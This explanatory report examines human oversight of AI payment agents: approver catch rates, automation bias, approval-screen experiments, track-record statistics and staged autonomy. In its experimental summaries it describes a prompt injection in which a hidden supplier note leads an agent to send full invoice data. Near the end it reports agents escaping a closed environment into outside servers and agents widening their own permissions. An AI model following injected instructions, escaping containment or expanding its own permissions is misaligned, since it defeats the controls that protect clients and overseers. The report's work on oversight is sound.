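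Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act provides for US consumers to obtain their financial data and share it with others, under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was still revising in early 2026. Banks could satisfy such a right with read-only access, so it would not force them to let agents make payments. Competition may still suffer if each bank decides which providers can connect, because some of those providers help customers leave the bank.

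Banks can let outside firms move customers' money without accepting shared passwords, as they do in the UK. Since 2022, the UK's nine largest current-account providers have had to support "sweeping", which moves money between accounts in the customer's own name. The customer approves limits once, such as £500 a month into a savings account at another bank, and an authorised firm can then make the transfers without asking each time.

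Banks have good security reasons to refuse shared passwords, but those reasons do not justify keeping out an agent that has its own credentials, a signed mandate and a low spending limit. JPMorgan Chase says it is working on a safer way for agents to connect. If it lets Smart Cash move a customer's savings under a standing instruction but refuses the same instruction from an equally secure outside agent, its motive is more likely to be keeping deposits than security.

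## How well does human approval catch errors?

The case for reviewing an agent's larger payments assumed that an approver stops 80% of the wrong ones. Banks don't appear to have published the real figure. In recent experiments with other kinds of approver, the share of errors caught ranged from about 14% to 76%. The lowest result came from people who had to spot one dangerous request among many routine ones, which is much closer to a bank approver's job.

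### Why approvers miss errors

Automation bias leads an approver to accept a proposal because a usually reliable system produced it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval screen normally shows the agent's answer first. An employee who reads "the amount matches the purchase order" has little reason to open the purchase order.

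Alert fatigue comes from the number of requests. People who see the same kind of prompt all day stop reading it, whether it is a cookie notice, a browser warning or a payment approval. Even an approver who distrusts the agent can click "approve" out of habit.

Errors are also rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, an employee who checks 60 large payments a day would see a wrong one about every 17 working days, and could be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything unread. The employee may also get little feedback, because a missed error can be discovered weeks later in another department.

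In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects visual search. People looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of an airport baggage check. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Checking an invoice is a different task, so the effect may be smaller or larger, but wrong payments are even rarer, at one in 1,000.

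An approver's vigilance therefore probably falls as the agent improves. Suppose a better model cuts the agent's error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and this causes the approver's catch rate to drop from 80% to 20%. Out of 100,000 payments, the number of wrong ones that go through falls from 20 to 8, so the bank is safer. But the approver now stops only 2 wrong payments instead of 80, while reviewing the same number of payments.

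Approvers can also lose the knowledge they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. For example, someone who has only ever approved an agent's work may not know what a particular supplier's invoices usually look like, as a clerk who has prepared payments for ten years would.

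### How often people approve

The most extensive data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do push back on some things, but a plan can be harmless and still not suit the user. The number of users who arrange not to see the requests at all is more telling. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

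People also approve differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking throughout about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble, which moves people from in the loop to on the loop. That can work for code, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version, but it would work badly for a Faster Payment, which has usually arrived before anyone can interrupt.

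Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how many dangerous requests people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

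Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. If the testers and the checker had both reviewed every command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than the checker alone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automatic checker the default. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bank employee whose approvals are logged by name. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for a bank. The decline over a session is more worrying, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

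Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

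Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a bank can prevent careless approval with a training video about fraud.

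People did better in an experiment with few requests and many bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Some of what they let through was fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

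### Citibank's Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, three people approved a transaction at Citibank that sent almost $900 million of the bank's own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank had meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. No AI was involved, but the case shows how a payment can pass several human checks when everyone misunderstands the same screen. The federal trial court in Manhattan described the events in its February 2021 opinion.

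Citibank administered a loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Revlon was rearranging the loan with some lenders and owed interest to all of them. The easiest way to handle this in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay at the bank.

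To divert the principal, an employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The contractor who prepared the transaction filled in only "principal". A second contractor checked it, and a senior Citibank employee gave final approval, writing: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three people believed the one field was enough, but Citibank's manual required all three fields.

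Before the money left, the software displayed a warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. But the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would also have been true of a correct transaction. It didn't show how much money would leave, so an approver could read every word on the screen and still think the amount was $7.8 million.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. The trial court agreed. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* (2022) reports that a federal appeals court overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) reports that Citibank had settled with all ten by mid-December. Recovering from one mistaken approval took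 more than two years, even though Citibank knew who had the money.

The final approver checked where the principal was going and got the wrong answer, so alert fatigue doesn't explain this error well. Having three people involved didn't help much because they shared a false belief about the software. If each had independently had a 20% chance of missing the mistake, all three would have missed it less than 1% of the time. A fourth person with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too.

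The approvers would have had a much better chance of catching the error if the request had stated the outcome: "This will send almost $900 million to lenders outside the bank. The interest due is $7.8 million." Software can generate such a message by comparing the amount leaving the bank with the amount owed.

### Does a better screen help?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of statement in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, an agent reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note make it copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are both allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

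The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
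| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. After adjustment, the plausible range is from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People using the richer screens also refused slightly more safe requests.

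Raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% would justify an extra 17 seconds per payment, but a bank's approvers might do much worse with the same screen. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the participants had good reason to stay alert. The consequence statement also depends on software that works out what the agent has done. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their software detected 89% of violations, and an approver would see no warning about the rest.

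A clearer display can even make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, in which participants checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. When the task was to calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes, people working with the agent got a wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts.

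In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, so an approver should not judge a payment by how sensible the agent's steps sound. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence for overseers.

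### Judgement calls in lending and hiring

A payment to the wrong account is clearly an error, but whether to lend someone money is often a matter of judgement. To test whether human oversight prevents discrimination in such decisions, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

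Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job. About a third had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals knew which model they had, and those with the generic model read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That group was as likely to follow the generic model's advice as the other group was to follow the fair model's.

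The professionals had a financial reason to do this. They earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the generic model predicted performance somewhat more accurately, so the result is weaker evidence of blind trust in AI. But a loan officer with targets to meet faces a similar conflict, and participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

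Human approvers can also add errors. The fair model's advice reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their performance and possible biases. The guidance is easy to write for payments, where staff should refuse if the account number differs from the one on file and nobody has phoned the supplier. It is harder for loans, because a bank has to decide what its staff should do when the more profitable recommendation is also discriminatory.

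### What a low catch rate costs

With the same £4 review and 0.1% error rate as before, the break-even rule gives these thresholds:

| Catch rate | Source of the figure | Smallest loss worth a review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The earlier assumption | £5,000 |
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, with the consequence stated | £5,300 |
| 60% | Yan, approving every action | £6,700 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, with a short description | £8,900 |
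| 20% | An illustrative poor approver | £20,000 |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers, on average | £29,400 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | £80,000 |

The higher catch rates come from experiments in which at least a third of the requests were bad, and the lowest comes from an experiment with one bad request per session. This fits with people missing errors more often when errors are rare, although the experiments also differed in tasks, participants and incentives.

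At a catch rate of 80%, reviewing every payment above £5,000 left the bank £3,440 a day better off. At 20%, the same reviews would leave it only £80 a day better off. At 5%, reviewing even the 60 payments above £20,000 would cost about £60 a day more than it saved.

A bank would often do better to improve the reviews than to abandon them. On those 60 large payments, raising the catch rate from 20% to 80% would prevent another £2,160 of losses a day, or £36 per payment. A two-minute review costs £4, so the bank could spend an extra 18 minutes on each payment before the added checking cost more than it saved.

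### Fewer and better-chosen checkpoints

The consultancy Deloitte argues that human-in-the-loop designs may be "insufficient, or even counterproductive" for agents in banking. Putting a person at every step of an agent's decision chain could cancel the efficiency gains, and staff who trust the agent too much may start to approve its work without checking it. Deloitte suggests that banks use more human-on-the-loop supervision, with "guardian agents" that monitor other agents and flag problems.

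The point about efficiency applies mainly to approving intermediate steps, not the final release. A more serious risk is that frequent requests could make the employee less attentive. If an agent asked for approval five times for each of 60 large payments a day, the employee would get 300 requests, only 60 of which could move money. After approving four harmless searches, they would probably give the fifth request less thought than it deserved.

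Oversight that exists only on paper can also weaken other controls. Account numbers might go unchecked because a developer leaves out an automatic check, expecting the human approver to catch any errors, while the approver assumes the software has already checked them.

But fewer requests don't always lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, another group of 35 people first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action.

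The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the problem was mostly how they answered the requests. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Still, it suggests a bank gains little by cutting requests unless it also chooses carefully which ones remain.

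A bank should use software for cases where it already knows the right answer and people for cases that a rule can't settle. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly found that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

A well-chosen checkpoint also makes errors more common among the items people review. If one in fifty payments to a changed account number is fraudulent and an employee reviews ten such payments a day, they will see a fraud about once a week. That gives them more reason to stay alert than one error every 17 working days. Even if they caught only 20% of the frauds, reviewing these payments would be worthwhile whenever the possible loss was above £1,000.

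### Testing the approvers

IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit human oversight and monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These measurements can reveal a problem, but they don't measure the share of errors that people catch. If 0.1% of payments contained errors, a perfect approver who saw 60 payments a day would refuse about 15 a year, while one who caught 20% of errors would refuse three. Both would approve at least 99.9% of payments, so a manager could hardly distinguish them by approval rate alone.

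Response times are more useful for finding the worst cases. If an approval requires opening an invoice and comparing two account numbers, an employee who takes four seconds hasn't done it. A long response time proves much less, because the employee may have been doing something else. A manager could also look for changes over the day, such as a median that falls from 90 seconds in the morning to 15 in the afternoon.

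Planting errors is a direct way to measure the catch rate. Airports do this with X-ray machines that occasionally add the image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag. For every 50 real payments, a bank could add a false one to the queue, with a wrong amount or a changed account number, and record whether the approver refuses it. The payment system must block the test payment even if the approver accepts it. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its experiment, where only the text of the request changed and no dangerous command could run.

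With 60 payments a day, this would produce 100 tests in about four months. An approver who caught 80 of them would probably have a true catch rate between 72% and 88%. Real errors would take more than six years to produce as many cases, and the bank might never learn of some that the approver missed. The tests would cost about £5 a day in extra reviews. They would also give the approver a bad payment to find almost every day, which should help them stay alert.

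The planted errors need to be realistic. If they are absurd, such as a £4 million bill for office chairs, approvers will catch them easily and the bank will overestimate how well its staff detect real fraud. The bank should model the errors on past forgeries and change them often enough that staff can't learn the pattern. Approvers should know that tests take place, but not which payments are tests.

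If a bank requires written reasons, approvers can paste the same sentence every time. The bank would do better to ask for a fact that the approver has to find, such as the last four digits of the account on file or the name of the person who confirmed the change by phone. To reduce anchoring, it could also have the approver enter the account number from the invoice before seeing the number the agent entered. If either check takes a minute, it would add an hour of work for 60 payments a day and more than 16 hours for 1,000, so these checks suit only the most important payments.

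Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their job skills. Payment approvers, for example, could prepare a few payments themselves each week. Test results can help a bank set the length of each shift. If approvers catch 80% of planted errors in their first 30 requests but only 40% in later ones, someone else should take over after the thirtieth.

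## Under what conditions could agents be given more autonomy?

The reasons for approving a payment in advance apply to some payments much more than to others. A bank can easily reverse a transfer between a client's own accounts, and a wrong payment of £800 usually loses no more than £800. A bank can therefore relax approval for one kind of payment at a time, once it has evidence that six conditions hold:

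| Condition | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible action | The bank has recovered nearly all the money from past mistakes of this kind | A written recall procedure |
| Capped loss | The payment system refuses a test payment that would exceed the cap | A limit in the agent's instructions |
| Tested performance | Enough correct payments of the same kind, made with the current model | A high score on a general benchmark |
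| Reliable monitoring | Staff or software stop planted faults within a set time | A dashboard |
| Clear liability | A contract says who pays for which failure, and that party has the money or insurance | A general promise to take responsibility |
| A way to withdraw permission | In a drill, the agent stops and staff take over its work | An off-switch that nobody has tried |

Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. If the bank can reverse almost any transfer between a client's own accounts, it hardly needs to know the agent's exact error rate. Supplier payments are hard to reverse, so the bank has to rely more on caps, performance and monitoring.

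Caps and monitoring together determine how much a fault can cost. Suppose the agent releases the 740 daily payments of up to £5,000 without approval. They average £800, so about £74,000 leaves the bank each hour. A fault that makes every payment wrong could lose the bank £74,000 if staff take an hour to stop it, or about £12,000 if they take ten minutes. A daily cap of £650,000 limits the loss even if nobody notices until the evening. To measure its response time, the bank could send a deliberately wrong payment to an account it controls and see how long the alarm takes. IMDA advises deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, from scheduling a review for minor ones to halting the agent for serious ones.

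On liability, the bank needs to check whether its insurance policies cover agents' failures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), exposure to these failures is concentrated in existing types of insurance, such as cover for cyber incidents, directors' liability and technology firms' professional errors. A policy written with employees in mind may not clearly cover a payment that no employee approved.

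To withdraw an agent's permission to act alone, a bank needs staff who can take over the work as well as a way to switch the agent off. If the bank suddenly had to approve those 740 payments again, at two minutes each, it would need about 25 more hours of staff time a day. IMDA also warns that staff may no longer know how to do critical work by hand when an agent fails. A bank without the staff and skills to take over can't stop the agent without also stopping its clients' payments.

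### What a clean record proves

Suppose the bank checks 3,000 of the agent's payments and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero, because the agent may have been lucky. If the agent gets a share p of payments wrong, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any error rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

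A clean record of 3,000 payments therefore supports an error rate below about 0.1%, and it takes about 30,000 to support one below 0.01%. The bank needs a separate record for each kind of payment, because an agent that handles small routine invoices well may do worse on large or unusual ones. The riskiest payments are also the rarest, so their records grow slowly:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean payments needed | All payments (1,000 a day) | Above £20,000 (60 a day) | Changed account number (10 a day) |
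|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 working days | 50 | 300 |
| 0.025% | 12,000 | 12 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 | 500 | 3,000 |

An agent can still qualify after making an error, but the bank needs a larger sample to support an error rate below 0.1%. It needs about 4,700 payments with one error and about 6,300 with two. The bank should choose the sample size and the number of errors it will accept before the test starts. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would make at least one error in 3,000 payments 78% of the time, so a test of that size that allows no errors would usually reject it.

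Restarting the count after each error causes the opposite problem. An agent with an error rate of 0.15%, which is too high, would on average produce a run of 3,000 without an error within about 60 working days, and a bank that waited for such a run would then give it more autonomy.

All these figures assume that the bank detects every error. If checkers notice only 20% of errors, 3,000 payments with no known error show only that the error rate is probably below 0.5%, and the bank would need 15,000 such payments to support a rate below 0.1%. The bank can estimate the share of errors that checkers notice by planting some, as it can to test its approvers. It may learn of other errors only when a supplier complains, so it should wait perhaps two months before counting a payment as correct.

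The calculation also treats each payment as an independent test. If 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the bank has run only 30 tests. A flaw that affects every payment at once is even harder to rule out. If a software fault spoils all payments on one day in 1,000, as in the earlier example, the bank would still see 30 faultless days in a row 97% of the time. It would need about 3,000 faultless working days, or 12 years, to rule out such a fault with 95% confidence. A track record that long is impractical, so the bank has to limit the damage with caps and monitoring.

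Finally, an agent's record is a good guide only if its future cases resemble its past ones, and removing approval can itself change the cases it receives. If fraudsters learn that nobody looks at payments below £5,000, they will send forged invoices for £4,900, and the old record would contain few of these.

### Why a model update can void the record

A record of 30,000 correct payments describes the model, instructions and tools that produced them. If the vendor replaces the model, the record is still true, but it is about a different agent. Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies. An evaluation of the old model can still be genuine and unexpired but no longer justify anything the new model does. Evidence can also stop applying when an agent changes its own memory or learns a new skill, even though its name and login stay the same.

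IMDA suggests a full governance review for major changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, and a lighter one for small changes to the instructions. The lighter review seems too weak for payments unless it includes a test, because one new sentence about how to read amounts could affect every invoice.

The bank can rebuild part of the record quickly by running the new model on 30,000 stored invoices, with payments switched off, and comparing the results with the payments it now knows to be correct. This would catch many reading errors, but it wouldn't show how the model responds to new forgeries or behaves with access to live systems. The bank therefore also needs a period of live work with human approval. For payments above £20,000, gathering enough evidence that the error rate is below 0.01% takes 500 working days, or about two years, and the vendor may well replace the model before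 then.

### Sorting the work and the agents

Before the software company Dayos deployed its agent for handling IT requests, it decided how much autonomy to allow for each type of request. According to IMDA, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

The answers produced the three tiers described earlier: the user confirms the agent's fix for about 60% of requests, an engineer approves it for 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. The first tier holds only minor, fully reversible requests. A reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks, using a record of how the agent classified each request and how confident it was. Dayos will reconsider some requests in the last tier once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in practice.

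A bank could use the same three questions to sort its payments. But Dayos has not published error rates or a threshold for moving a type of request to another tier. Its lowest tier also includes requests for system access, where the user who confirms the agent's fix is the one who wants the access.

The drug company MSD classifies agents rather than requests, assigning each agent to one of five levels of agency based on factors such as what it can do, which data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle go through an impact assessment. Higher levels can require testing and a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents act, and won't enable those levels until the software is in place.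 A bank taking the same approach would refuse any automatic release until it had a working checkpoint in the payment system, however good the agent's record was.

An organisation can also widen an agent's use gradually. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own developers, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks. It is now extending the agents to developers in other government agencies, and contractors will follow. A bank could similarly start with a few clients who agree to take part, so that an early fault doesn't affect all its clients.

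### Certificates, continuous authorisation and guarantees

Dayos and MSD assess their own agents, but Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, should issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a particular level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with its current model, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although minor changes could get a faster review.

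Such a certificate would show a bank how much an agent involves its user, but not how often the agent is right. An agent could stop for every required approval and still propose many wrong payments. The certificate is therefore better evidence that an approval step works than that the bank can remove it.

Shajari's continuous authorisation adjusts an agent's authority while the agent is working. The owner sets a ceiling, and within it the system grants only as much authority as the current evidence and the owner's policy justify. Shajari tested this on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the agent could at first place orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the system reduced it from level A3, where it traded on its own, to A1, where it could only propose trades. Its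 order limit fell to $1,000 and it lost access to live trading. The system restored the agent's authority when the market returned to conditions that the evaluation had covered.

Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the same evidence left the agent trading live on its own, with a $5,000 limit. So owners who agree completely about the evidence could still grant different amounts of autonomy, because they differ in how much risk they accept.

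In another test, the system authorised an order and then reduced the agent's authority before the order went out. The gateway rejected the order because its authorisation was out of date. A bank needs the same protection, or queued payments would still go out after it withdrew permission for them.

These tests show that the software followed its rules in a few scripted situations, not that the rules prevent losses. The system also can't respond to a change that nobody thought to monitor. Shajari describes giving an agent more autonomy in stages as evidence grows, but didn't test this approach.

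A financial guarantee deals with the losses that remain. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose an "Agentic Risk Standard" that fixes in advance who pays if an agent fails. In their example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2:

1. The user puts the fee in escrow, where neither side can take it until the job is finished and checked.
2. An underwriter, who accepts risk in return for payment, assesses the job. It asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the agent's provider for $1 of collateral.
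3. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10 and the agent makes the exchange.
4. An evaluator checks the receipt. If the exchange is correct, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If it isn't, the user gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss, and the provider may lose the collateral.

If the underwriter declines or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can proceed only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk. When a software assistant acts for the user, the release needs approval from the assistant and from either the user or the underwriter. An underwriter's approval could therefore replace a person's, although the user must still agree to the premium. A bank that wanted to insure 740 unattended payments a day would need one policy covering them all.

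Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only its expected losses, the scheme cut users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Doubling the premium kept it solvent, but users then chose cover for 13% of jobs instead of 45%, and the scheme cut losses by only 24%. These figures depend on assumptions about users and agents, not on data from real ones. Hua and colleagues identify estimating the risk as the main obstacle. An underwriter would need much the same track record as the bank would, so a guarantee can't replace that record.

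Even with a guarantee, human review can save money on large payments. Suppose an insurer knows that the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong and charges 20% more than its expected loss. Insuring a £36,500 payment without review would cost about £44. If an employee who catches 80% of errors reviewed it first, the premium would fall to about £9 and the review would cost £4. Insuring an £800 payment without review would cost about £1, so a £4 review wouldn't be worth paying for.

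### The payments agent in three stages

Continuous authorisation suits the payments agent best of these schemes, because it can reduce the agent's authority as soon as the evidence stops applying. The bank could set up three stages:

| Stage | What the agent releases alone | Record needed to reach the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Payments up to £5,000 | 3,000 payments in this range without an error |
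| 3 | Payments up to £20,000 | 12,000 payments between £5,000 and £20,000 without an error |

At every stage, an employee still approves larger payments, changed account numbers, new suppliers and possible sanctions matches. The limits follow from the break-even rule, which justifies a limit of £5,000 at an error rate of 0.1% and £20,000 at 0.025%. About 200 payments a day fall between these amounts, so building the record for stage 3 takes at least 60 working days. The bank could use larger samples that allow a few errors, to avoid rejecting good agents through bad luck. It should also meet the other conditions before each promotion, including a successful drill.

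After the agent is promoted, an employee should still audit one in twenty of its automatic payments, or 37 a day at stage 2. Otherwise the agent's record would depend on complaints, and the bank might not notice that the agent was getting worse.

Several events should reduce the agent's authority:

- If anyone changes the model, instructions or tools, the agent returns to stage 1 until it passes a test on stored invoices and a new period of live work.
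- If two wrong payments have the same cause, the system holds all similar payments until someone has fixed it.
- If staff confirm nine or more errors in a week at stage 2, the agent returns to stage 1.
- If the day's payments reach the cap or the monitoring stops working, the system holds the rest.
- If the agent tries to do something forbidden, such as editing the list of suppliers, it returns to stage 1 and someone investigates.

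A single error shouldn't be enough to demote an agent. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 3,700 automatic payments a week would include about four errors, a number the bank accepted when it chose the limit. At that rate, nine or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks.

The system can demote the agent automatically, but a manager should approve each promotion, because a mistaken promotion can cost a client money while a mistaken demotion takes up some staff time. The bank could waive this approval after short interruptions. If the database of account numbers goes offline for an hour, for example, the agent could regain its authority when the database is back online, as it did when the market returned to normal in Shajari's test.

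The bank makes most of the savings by stage 2. Even if the agent's error rate is as high as 0.1%, that stage leaves the bank about £2,340 a day better off than reviewing everything, after paying for the audits. Stage 3 adds about £360 a day. Releasing payments above £20,000 without review would lose money even if the agent had shown an error rate of 0.01%, because each review would cost £4 and prevent an average loss of £4.80, provided that approvers still caught 80% of errors.

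### How far should autonomy go?

One view is that people should approve only exceptional cases as agents prove reliable. Stability Solutions, a company described in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects to drop this step as the agent becomes safer. The case for reducing approval is strong when an agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and its approvers rarely notice the mistakes it still makes. The approvers could then spend their time on doubtful cases.

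The best reply is that a good record is least useful for predicting the worst failures, such as a flaw in every copy of the agent or a new kind of attack. Autonomy is also harder to take back than to grant, because the bank may no longer have experienced approvers. These risks justify firm caps and enough trained staff to resume approval, but not reviewing 740 small payments a day.

Others hold that some actions should always need a person. For very large payments, the arithmetic supports this view. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a £4 review of a £5 million payment is worthwhile unless the error rate is below one in a million. Showing such a rate would take three million error-free payments, far more than most banks will ever make at that size. For decisions such as accepting a politically exposed client, often no later fact shows whether the decision was right, so an agent can't build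 up a record of correct ones.

However, if approvers stop reading the requests, a permanent rule that agents must always ask a person adds delay and a name in the log but little protection. This is a serious objection for medium-sized payments, but not for the largest. An approver who caught only 5% of errors would still be worth at least £4 on a £5 million payment if the agent made at least one error in every 62,500 payments.

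Mitchell, Ghosh and two other researchers take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they see no clear benefit in giving it up completely. One of their examples is from 1980, when US warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

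"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is mainly concerned with systems that can write and run their own code without human constraints, which is a broader kind of autonomy than paying small invoices unasked. The best reply to the paper is that people can stop approving single actions and still keep control through limits the agent can't change, as they have with card-fraud models for decades. Feng and colleagues agree with the paper that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they think careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent can't affect the outside world.

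The events of 2026 weaken the argument for giving agents more autonomy in closed environments, because OpenAI's agents got out of one and into Hugging Face's servers, but they don't show that every limit fails. A limit is more likely to hold for a payments agent that lacks the credential to release large payments than for one that can write code and look for other credentials. If an agent can widen its own permissions, a cap of £5,000 no longer limits what the bank could lose, and the bank should not connect that agent to its payment system.
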